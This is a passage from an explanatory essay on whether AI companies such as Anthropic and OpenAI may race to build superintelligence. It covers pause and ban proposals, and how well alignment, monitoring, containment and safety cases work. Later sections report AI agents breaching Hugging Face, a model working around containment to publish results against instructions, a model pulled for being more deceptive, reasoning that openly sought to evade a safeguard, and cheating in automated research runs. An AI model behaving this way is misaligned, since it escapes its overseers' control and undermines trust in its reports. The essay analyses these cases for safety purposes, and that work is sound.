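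Carlsmith also does not accept Bostrom's kind of argument for haste. He thinks medicine, wealth and other direct benefits do not currently justify the risk of building superintelligence. This is probably true, in his view, even for a selfish person, who would do better to wait at least a few years while safety research improved. The only viable justification he sees is that somebody else may build it otherwise. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to try.

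He nevertheless thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. Anthropic contributes to the race, but it can also study the most capable models and publish what it learns, show the public how models misbehave, support regulation, and raise the alarm when the time comes. He also worries that Anthropic has attracted too many of the people who care about safety. This may leave other organisations short of talent and make Anthropic's employees less willing to criticise it.

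Carlsmith is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. This doubt is especially damaging because stopping may be the most valuable thing a careful company could do, and it would also be among the most expensive. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out on its own and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it shares freely, but he wishes he were more confident that it would.

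The evidence from Anthropic's past is mixed. Some early investors apparently thought it had committed not to push the frontier forward, and it later pushed the frontier forward. Carlsmith says that breaking such a commitment would be bad, but he believes the company was genuinely reluctant because it took costly steps to hold back. He is more critical of the secret agreements, since abandoned, that stopped departing staff from criticising the company.

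### Whether an individual may work there

An employee doesn't have to defend everything an employer does. Carlsmith assumes by default that a new employee will strengthen whatever an organisation is already doing, so joining a harmful organisation will usually do harm. But some jobs can have the opposite effect. For example, a safety researcher at a reckless company might prevent more harm than she contributes to. Carlsmith knows people at organisations he considers worse than Anthropic, and he thinks the work they do there is right.

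He recognises that work with good results can still be morally forbidden. On that question, he relies mainly on a strong intuition that people such as Hubinger are acting permissibly. That is fairly weak evidence, since it is easy to think well of people one knows and is about to work with.

The kind of job matters a great deal. An engineer who trains larger models, as Coxon did, contributes directly to the race, so to defend his work he needs something like Amodei's whole argument to be correct. Someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour can reject that argument and still defend her work, if it makes the models safer without speeding up their development much. Nielsen would reply that her work makes them easier to sell, which may bring superintelligence closer.

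Carlsmith admits that his job is less obviously useful than safety testing. He thinks most of the danger comes from models that disobey instructions such as Claude's constitution, and better instructions won't help if a model ignores them. He took the job partly because obedient models could also be dangerous, just as it was dangerous for King Midas to be granted his wish that everything he touched turn to gold.

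Someone who fears AI could instead campaign for restraint. One reader of Carlsmith's essay wanted him to work as a lobbyist or diplomat towards an international treaty. Carlsmith supports restraint but thinks somebody must also use the extra time it provides to learn how to make AI safe. He also says an AI company is well placed to help with restraint, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger.

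He also sets some conditions for himself. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he is free to write about AI in general as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He says he will have a strong reason to leave if he can't write as much as he wants to. He promises to admit his mistake and leave if he decides that working there is wrong. These conditions make it easier to leave a harmful job, though they can't make it permissible to do one.

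### The charge of self-serving reasoning

The argument for taking part lets people do exciting, well-paid work while believing they are protecting humanity. The reader who wanted Carlsmith to pursue a treaty thought his essay fully justified refusing the job, and accused him of using convoluted reasoning to accept it. Another reader replied that Carlsmith simply disagreed about how strong the objections were.

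A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* made a more specific criticism, asking why Carlsmith felt comfortable accepting shares in the company. The commenter thought that someone whose work might show that further training is unsafe should not stand to lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith had promised to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave and to lose the value of the shares, but he acknowledged that some risk of bias remained. He could have removed much of that risk by refusing the shares.

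Häggström suspects that Amodei's main temptation is glory rather than money. He quotes the end of *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's essay on the risks of AI, as evidence that Amodei sees himself as a superhero leading humanity to a glorious future. Häggström warns that high intelligence doesn't reliably protect anyone from motivated reasoning. Häggström is speculating about another man's mind, which he himself has called fraught and potentially uncharitable.

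Bias is a particular danger here because nobody can check the numbers. Suppose a founder in the invented example believes his company's risk would be 10% when it would really be 15%. He thinks his entry lowers the total risk by three percentage points before counting acceleration, but the true figure is only 1.5. If acceleration adds two points, his entry raises the total risk by half a point, though he sincerely believes it lowers it.

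Amodei's best reply is to point to the revenue and commercial lead that Anthropic has given up. Zvi agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't, or circumstances leave it no choice. A commitment made in advance would be stronger evidence if it stated which findings would make Anthropic stop and gave someone else the power to enforce it.

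Critics doubt that Anthropic's present structure could do this. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays the complaint that the company's governance is weak and opaque, and that fundraising and competition influence its decisions more than formal safety rules do. Another reader of Carlsmith's essay asked whether investors would replace Amodei if he tried to leave the race. As that reader understood it, a trust controlled three of the five seats on Anthropic's board in November 2024, so investors alone could not dismiss him. But a large enough majority of voting shareholders could change the trust and then replace the board. Whether Amodei can keep his promise to stop if he loses confidence in safety therefore depends partly on those shareholders.

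## The case for restraint that binds every developer

Even if Amodei kept his promise to stop, Anthropic's rivals could continue. Many people who fear advanced AI therefore think the main duty, shared by developers and governments, is to agree on common limits and obey them. They think each company's own duty depends largely on how it can help bring those limits about.

The more developers a limit binds, the longer it can last. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, it might take a couple of years for someone in a third country to catch up. A halt by every country could last for decades. These estimates are rough and date from November 2025, but they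 show how someone can think a joint pause is essential while also thinking that a pause by one country would be nearly useless.

People who agree on this still disagree about how strict the limits should be. Some want a permanent ban, while others only want governments to develop the tools a slowdown would need.

### Prohibitions

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the bill would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place, and would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. The ban would remain even if researchers learned how to make superintelligence safe. A ban that lasts that long is hard to justify by the danger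 alone, though some people may think humans should never share the world with something so much cleverer than themselves. The bill would also bind only developers under American law, so those in other countries could continue.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are both met: scientists broadly agree that it will be developed safely and kept under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The second condition requires a kind of public consent, so scientific agreement alone would not be enough. The signatories did not say how many scientists make a consensus, who would enforce the prohibition, or what a company should do before it is in place.

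Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, drafted an agreement to show what such a prohibition might look like. They measure training runs in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations the chips perform. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so nobody could train another model on that scale, but people could keep using existing AI.

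A limit on computation gets weaker as research advances, because better methods produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation. The draft therefore also forbids research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement and put pressure on countries that refused to join.

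The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which the authors think might take decades. They admit that it would sacrifice useful technology, end the United States' lead and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they consider a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. Societies already take strict precautions, as in the nuclear industry, against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

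For anyone who shares Bostrom's concerns, the strongest objection to the halt is that it could last too long. In about 13 years, about 800 million people, or a tenth of the world's population, would die. If superintelligence could have saved all of them, a halt that removed a 10% risk of extinction would lose more lives than it saved if it lasted any longer than that. The halt could last longer before this happened if superintelligence would have saved only some of them, and far longer if future generations count. Still, someone who puts the risk at 10% and cares only about people now alive could support a halt of five years and oppose one of thirty.

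### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, without waiting for a treaty. Lifland (2026) describes the group's plan in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The pause is meant to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race whatever happens, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they can without losing to China, while the government looks for ways to slow China down.

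Pausing before negotiating helps a country's credibility, because it isn't very convincing when it asks others to stop while its own companies race ahead. But once it has stopped, it has less to offer in return, and its main remaining threat is to start again. The first pause also can't last much longer than the American lead unless the United States is willing to fall behind. If Scher and colleagues are right about the lead, negotiators would have about six months.

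AI Futures Project's earlier post *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as moderating when AI above a given capability level is developed in a particular place. The group's most ambitious plan put international coordination before serious domestic rules, but the group accepts that in practice it may be good to start domestically.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei does not want a pause. In November 2026 he proposed five principles for American law:

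1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents to the public.
2. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and the government could block those that put the public at unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one.
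5. The law would slow the frontier itself, either by limiting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable or by blocking models above certain levels of capability until safeguards caught up.

According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance with that law to shield companies from liability for harm.

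The fourth principle, the most specific, would make companies wait before using a new model to develop its successor. The wait would initially be 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. The rule is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without people intervening or understanding the process. Under a 60-day rule, a company that finished a model on 1 January could use it for safety work at once, but its researchers would have to rely on older models to develop the successor until 2 March.

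The rule slows research by less than the full length of the wait because the older models remain available. Lifland projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and they assume the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

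Lifland disagrees more sharply with Amodei about the fifth principle. Amodei prefers limits on capability, set by an agency, while the AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research. The appeal of a capability limit is that it restricts only dangerous models and rewards developers who improve their safeguards. But someone has to judge how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards are good enough. Two of Lifland's colleagues, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, think nobody can yet do this reliably. Common Dreams reports their fear that companies would continue dangerous work with an official "stamp of approval". A cap on computing power avoids that judgement, but it also slows harmless research.

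### Whether one country can slow down enough

Lifland's main objection is that slowing down in one country can't make the risk "very small", which is what Amodei says the right choices can achieve. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that much would take many years of slower progress, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. The American lead over China is far shorter than that. He calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI nebulous, and doesn't expect them to change this.

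Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% and safety research halves it every year, which would be very fast progress. If the United States used all of a six-month lead for safety research, the risk would fall only to about 14%. Getting it below 1% would take more than four years. To reach 1% within six months, researchers would have to remove 95% of the risk.

Amodei's September plan included American efforts to coordinate with China on safety, while keeping the export controls that restrict its access to advanced chips. Lifland acknowledges that Amodei never explicitly says domestic rules would be enough. But the five principles are for American law, and in the invented example that law would leave most of the risk in place. Amodei could defend them as a useful reduction in risk or as a first step towards an international agreement. To claim that they would make the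 risk very small, he would have to explain why researchers need so little time.

### OpenAI's adjustable ceiling

A few hours after Amodei published his principles, OpenAI published its own in *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, write that AI should give people more power and keep them in control. They see this as a reason both to keep building smarter systems, which they call imperative, and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

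They propose "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, and would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold of capability. The first threshold would concern monitorability, meaning whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI believes that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control. Better alignment would therefore not be enough to remove the limits. Altman would let them rise as people became more confident in the safeguards and more capable themselves.

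The limit would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. If it gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the tokens that actually came next, its average loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

and its perplexity is e^*L*. Lower values mean better predictions. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives OpenAI's measurements of *L* on a fixed sample of the company's own code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks new capabilities may appear when *L* reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Perplexity is then about 2, so the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.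 He doesn't know what the capabilities would be, and he isn't proposing that range as the limit.

Perplexity would be a poor limit by itself. Companies test their models on different data, so their scores are not comparable, and further training can make a model more capable without changing its earlier score. Pachocki therefore wants the industry to combine several measures and agree on what developers must demonstrate before exceeding the limit. One of his examples is an alternative to monitoring models by reading their reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, as developers do now. He has not said where the first limit should be or when it should begin, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

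UA.News points out that OpenAI also doesn't explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. This is surprising, because less than three months earlier the company had asked for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). The Canadian commentator Downes (2026), in a short response that borrows OpenAI's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair for now, because the proposal doesn't put a number on its limit and so forbids nothing. But a limit that people can raise may still be a real one, just as drivers have to obey today's speed limit even if the government may change it next year.

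### Tools for a slowdown

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks for less than any of these proposals. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

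The signatories are not asking for a pause, and many disagree about what should come next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but that he signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked reaction to a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that the world is in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the tools themselves before the government gets involved.

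Having a way to slow AI development doesn't commit anyone to using it, so someone who doubts that AI will ever need slowing can still want the option in case they are wrong. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, suggests that experts first set thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks. If companies then crossed those thresholds, policymakers would give them incentives to move staff and computing power to other work, such as developing new uses for existing models.

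The table compares the main proposals, from strictest to loosest.

| Proposal | What it would limit | What would lift the limit | Who would enforce it | What companies should do before agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence permanently; other advanced AI for a time | Federal regulations would end the pause, but nothing would end the ban | US government | No duty until it becomes law |
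| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public buy-in | Not stated | Not stated |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | Ability to build superintelligence safely | Coalition led by the US and China | Help to bring the agreement about; stopping alone is not enough |
| Lifland | AI research and development | High confidence in safety, or failed talks and a China set on racing | US government, then the countries in a deal | Practise slowing down, for example with voluntary waits |
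| Amodei | Use of new models to build the next, and models whose safeguards lag behind | End of the wait, and adequate safeguards | US agencies and licensed auditors | Adopt the principles voluntarily |
| OpenAI | How far AI surpasses people | Proof of safeguards at each threshold | Not stated | Work with rivals on common standards |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | Does not apply | Not stated | Not stated |

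### What developers owe before there is an agreement

Häggström thinks developers must stop now. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after reading in Amodei's second essay that Anthropic's own waiting period would last only 14 days. He argues that neither speed is safe and that the driver has to stop.

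The comparison is convincing if there is only one car, but the AI race has several, and everyone dies if any of them goes over the edge. A driver who stops ensures that he won't be the one to kill everybody, but the others are still moving. If he could also have helped to stop them, he has done only part of what he owes.

Others think the duty to stop begins only when there is an agreement. Many collective duties work this way. Someone who believes taxes should be higher doesn't have to send the government extra money before the law changes. But a factory owner who believes the law should forbid dumping poison in the river has to stop dumping it even before the ban. The taxpayer is only failing to contribute to a public good, while the factory owner is harming people. AI developers are more like the factory owner, because each company's training runs create a danger of their own. Their best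 reply is Amodei's argument for taking part, which is that their work also makes AI safer overall than it would otherwise be.

Lifland's position is between these two. He wants the United States to pause before anyone else has agreed to, but he would let it resume if negotiations failed, for example because China refused to cooperate. So he treats a pause partly as a way to get an agreement, whereas Häggström treats stopping as something developers are obliged to do even if it persuades no one else.

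Amodei accepts a duty to go slower but not a duty to stop. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Infeasibility alone would excuse developers only until an agreement made a pause possible, but if a pause is also undesirable, they would have no duty to stop even then. Häggström wants developers to stop until they can show that AI is safe, while Amodei would continue unless he became convinced that nobody could build it safely. Most of the evidence today shows neither that AI is safe nor that nobody could build it safely.

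Amodei's rules could still lead to a pause. If the law blocked models above a certain capability until their safeguards were good enough, and no company could meet that standard, every company would have to stop at that level. OpenAI's thresholds could have the same effect, and the company says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. How much these proposals differ from a prohibition therefore depends mainly on where the first limit is and how much evidence a company needs to pass it. The rules would hardly slow anyone down if the standard were lenient, though a very strict standard might satisfy Häggström.

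Even if a company has no duty to pause before others agree to, it should not obstruct the rules it says are needed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, accuses Anthropic of doing this. According to Common Dreams, he says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted, an industry draft from October 2026, would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei's principles would do the opposite on both points. UA.News reports that after the draft leaked, one of Anthropic's top lobbyists promised to revise it, and Amodei now says getting his principles into law will be one of his top priorities. As a test, Bullock suggests that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

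## How sure a developer must be that its safety techniques work

Most proposals for restraint would let developers continue once their safeguards were good enough. To apply such a rule, we need to know how well the safeguards work now and how well they would have to work. People can agree about one and disagree about the other. For example, two people may accept that a safeguard stops 96 attacks out of 100 but disagree about whether that is good enough.

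### Five kinds of assurance

Alignment training rewards a model for behaving as its developers intend. Testing puts the model in situations where it could misbehave and records what it does. In monitoring, people or, more often, other AI systems watch the model while it works and read the reasoning it writes before it acts. Containment limits what the model can reach, for example by running it on computers with no internet connection. In an outside audit, independent experts such as embedded evaluators check the developer's claims.

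Developers combine these methods because none is reliable enough alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company depends mainly on containment and monitoring while it trains a model, because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Once employees or customers start using the model, it can reach far more of the outside world, so more depends on alignment, even though OpenAI can't yet fully trust it.

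Monitoring also has to be fast. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and its staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the model. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company has since built a control that can stop its research models within 35 seconds of an order. But someone still has to decide to give that order, and a program that can write code faster than any person can do a lot in the hour that decision may take.

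### Failures that researchers can measure

The most encouraging result of 2026 concerns alignment training. In August, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude had found ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deceiving users, flattering them, seeking power and cheating to get a higher score. Claude read the research literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a model for about half an hour, checked the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

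The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026). For example, if a model lied in 50 out of 100 test conversations, closing 26% of the gap would leave 37 conversations with lies, and closing 96% would leave two. The methods also improved scores on tests that Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

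Claude's best methods did better than the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after handing them in, while Claude could try many and keep the best, so the experiment doesn't show that Claude is the better scientist. In a more realistic trial, Claude spent about 60 hours on an early version of one of Anthropic's own models and closed 65% of the gap across all ten failures, nearly as much as the 72% closed by Anthropic's full training process.

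The technical report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner 2026), has a more cautious title than the announcement. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose failures for which good tests already existed, so they could judge each fix by a score instead of relying on a fallible person. They note that automated researchers could be dangerous on problems that people can't judge well, because the systems' mistakes might go unnoticed. The failure Häggström fears most, a model that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending, is one that people can't judge well.

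Some smaller doubts remain. Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* reports that Anthropic hasn't yet checked whether the fixes survive further training. The researchers also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, even though another AI agent was checking for it. In an earlier experiment, described in The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine copies of Claude far outperformed two people at getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one, but the winning method made no significant difference to a model that Anthropic was selling.

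Even so, the August study is evidence for Amodei's side. The companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research, which Lifland called nebulous, are now fairly concrete for failures that people can measure.

### The Hugging Face breach and what tests missed

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the most important evidence against relying on present methods, because containment and alignment both failed. OpenAI was testing the agents with reduced safeguards, so the attack doesn't show that its full protections would have failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes the attack as part of an attempt to complete a task, so it doesn't show that the agents wanted to escape human control either. That is only mildly reassuring, because a far more capable system could do far more damage while trying to complete a task.

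OpenAI described a less dramatic failure in the same month, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Employees had begun using a model designed to work alone for long periods, and it did things that the company's tests had not revealed. In one case, it was told to post some results only on an internal channel. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a way around its containment and then published the results on a public website, as the rules of the public contest it was working on required.

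OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole sessions instead of single actions, since each step could look harmless alone. When it replayed some earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught many more bad actions, and those they missed were minor. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover everything, so developers should begin with limited use, watch closely and be ready to stop. This advice is good only if the first failure is something like an embarrassing post on a website rather than a catastrophe.

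Newer models aren't always better behaved, either. Zvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. Testing caught the problem before release, and OpenAI acted on the results at some sacrifice. But the episode also shows that a developer can use all its latest methods and still produce a model less honest than the one before.

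OpenAI has also found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). In another of the July cases, the model openly wrote in its reasoning that it was trying to get around a safeguard. A model that left such remarks out would be much harder to catch. Developers therefore can't assume that a monitor that works on this year's model will work on next year's, though OpenAI's finding doesn't mean that monitoring has already failed.

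### From today's models to stronger ones

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four ways to argue that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause one, that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do great harm. If AI becomes much more powerful, people may instead defer to AI advisers that have earned their trust.

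Inability probably explains most of the safety of older models. GPT-5 did not kill everyone, but it probably couldn't have done so if it had tried. Its harmless record is therefore little evidence that a system that could would be safe. As models become more capable, developers can no longer use the argument from inability and have to rely on the others.

The Hugging Face breach weakens the argument from control, especially for models that are good at hacking. Anthropic's study gives some support to the argument from trustworthiness, but only for behaviour that researchers know how to test. Deferring to AI advisers is the least tested idea, and it can't replace trustworthiness because people would first need to know that the advisers were trustworthy.

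### What experts estimate

One recent survey of expert opinion is broader than the debate about extinction. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from around the world about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers.

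On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% if organisations and governments carried on as usual. That category covers abilities such as deception, hacking and designing weapons, whether a criminal uses them or the AI acts alone. The average estimate for races between developers was 16.6%, and 18 of the 24 risks averaged at least 10%. The estimates were lower if sensible precautions were assumed, but five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

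In these estimates, "catastrophic" had a much wider meaning than it has in arguments about extinction. It covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. A single very destructive hurricane can cost $100 billion. An expert could therefore answer 21.5% and still think extinction almost impossible. The categories also overlap, so we can't add the percentages to get a total risk.

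In the 2022 forecasting tournament, by contrast, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance of extinction by 2100. The surveys covered different harms over different periods, so their results don't contradict each other. Neither covered how likely a particular safety technique is to work, which is what a developer most needs to know.

### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne try to break the question into smaller ones. They ask how humanity might survive AI, rather than how AI might destroy it, and find four main ways. They then estimate the chance that each way fails if the earlier ones have failed, and multiply these chances together. The table uses their estimates for an imaginary person who puts most faith in alignment.

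| How humanity might survive | Chance it works | Chance it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: extremely powerful AI proves too hard to build | 10% | 90% |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans it | 20% | 80% |
| Alignment: the AI's goals keep it from destroying humanity | 50% | 50% |
| Oversight: people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | 40% | 60% |

The chance that all four fail is

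0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216

or 21.6%. Cappelen and his colleagues count humanity as destroyed if people die out, if their numbers collapse for thousands of years, or if AI becomes so dominant that they can no longer make meaningful choices. They do not count a mere loss of political control. They are also considering the next few thousand years, so their figure isn't comparable with a forecast for this decade.

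Oversight looks especially weak over a long period. Every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as a person, a switch or a piece of code. Even if oversight had only a one in 10,000 chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one such failure in 3,000 years would be 26%.

The result depends heavily on the chance assigned to each of the four ways of surviving. Someone who gives each a 90% chance gets a one in 10,000 chance of destruction, while someone who gives each 50% gets 6.25%, and someone who gives each 10% gets 66%. The method's inventors write that if each chance is between 5% and 25%, the risk of destruction is between roughly 24% and 81%. The upper figure is right, but the lower one should be 32%, because 0.75 to the fourth power is about 0.32.

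A more serious danger is forgetting that each estimate has to assume the earlier failures. Suppose there is an even chance that we live in an easy world, where each way of surviving has a 90% chance of working, or a hard one, where each has a 10% chance. Before we know which world it is, each has a 50% chance, so it's tempting to multiply four halves and get 6.25%. But the correct answer is the average of the results for the two worlds:

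½ × 0.0001 + ½ × 0.6561 = 0.328

The risk is about 33%, more than five times as high. Once the technical plateau has failed, we are probably in the hard world, and the chance that a ban works drops from 50% to 18%. Cappelen and his colleagues state the condition correctly, but people who fill in the table from intuition could easily ignore it. The same problem affects a company's layers of protection. If alignment, monitoring and containment would all fail against a sufficiently clever model, the three layers are much less reassuring than they seem.

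The layers can also work against each other. Cappelen and his colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans more powerful AI, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They suggest that campaigners should make better use of accidents and near misses, not that people should let accidents happen. The Hugging Face breach was arguably one such event.

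A developer about to succeed in building extremely powerful AI should also use a higher figure than 21.6%, which includes the chance that nobody ever builds it. That developer has ruled out both plateaus, so the relevant risk is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. If alignment and oversight failed independently, each could fail at most one time in ten to bring the risk down to 1%, and at most one time in a thousand to bring it down to one in a million.

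### Limits for aircraft and nuclear plants

Other dangerous industries have numerical limits on risk. Under American aviation guidance, any fault that would bring down an airliner should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator expects the risk of an accident that kills 100 or more people to be below one in 100,000 a year for each site, and would like it to be one in ten million. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, suggests that no industry should expose a member of the public to more than a one in 10,000 chance of death each year. It regards one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those two levels, a company must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

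If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the risk that it happens. A 10% risk spread over ten years is about 1% a year. That is 100 times the highest risk the Health and Safety Executive would tolerate for a member of the public, and 1,000 times the British nuclear limit for accidents that might kill only 100 people.

We can't simply scale the nuclear limit up to eight billion deaths. If the permitted risk fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for extinction would be about one in eight trillion a year, which is far below the risk from asteroids. Nobody could show that an AI company had met that limit.

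Bostrom could object that these industries offer ordinary benefits, such as faster travel, while superintelligence might save people from dying of old age. Regulators do allow for benefits to some extent. The Health and Safety Executive tolerates a risk of death of one in 1,000 a year for workers, who are paid for their jobs, and surgeons take much larger risks with dying patients. A limit for AI could therefore be higher than one for a power station. But a limit 100 times higher would need a very good argument, and the developer would have to be fairly sure of the benefits as well as the risks.

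The limits are also useful only if somebody can check them. Testing an aircraft for a billion hours would take 114,000 years, so engineers instead measure how often each part fails and calculate how often several parts would fail together. They also have a long record of accidents. Faults in aircraft systems had been causing about one serious accident in every ten million flight hours. The authorities assumed that an airliner might have about 100 such faults and divided the risk among them, which gave the figure of one in a billion for each.

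AI developers have no comparable list of parts with known failure rates. They could instead test the whole system many times. If a system passes *n* independent tests without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a model fails disastrously in fewer than one in a million tasks, a developer would need about three million tests with no failures. The tests would have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave as it does when nobody is testing it. OpenAI's experience in July shows how hard the first condition is to meet, and a deceptive model would violate the second.

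### Safety cases

A developer that can't calculate a failure rate can still explain why it thinks a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't reach the internet, list every route, and give evidence that each one is closed. Critics can then look for routes the developer missed or dispute the evidence. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about guesses presented as probabilities, because people can check whether a route is closed without agreeing on the chance of extinction.

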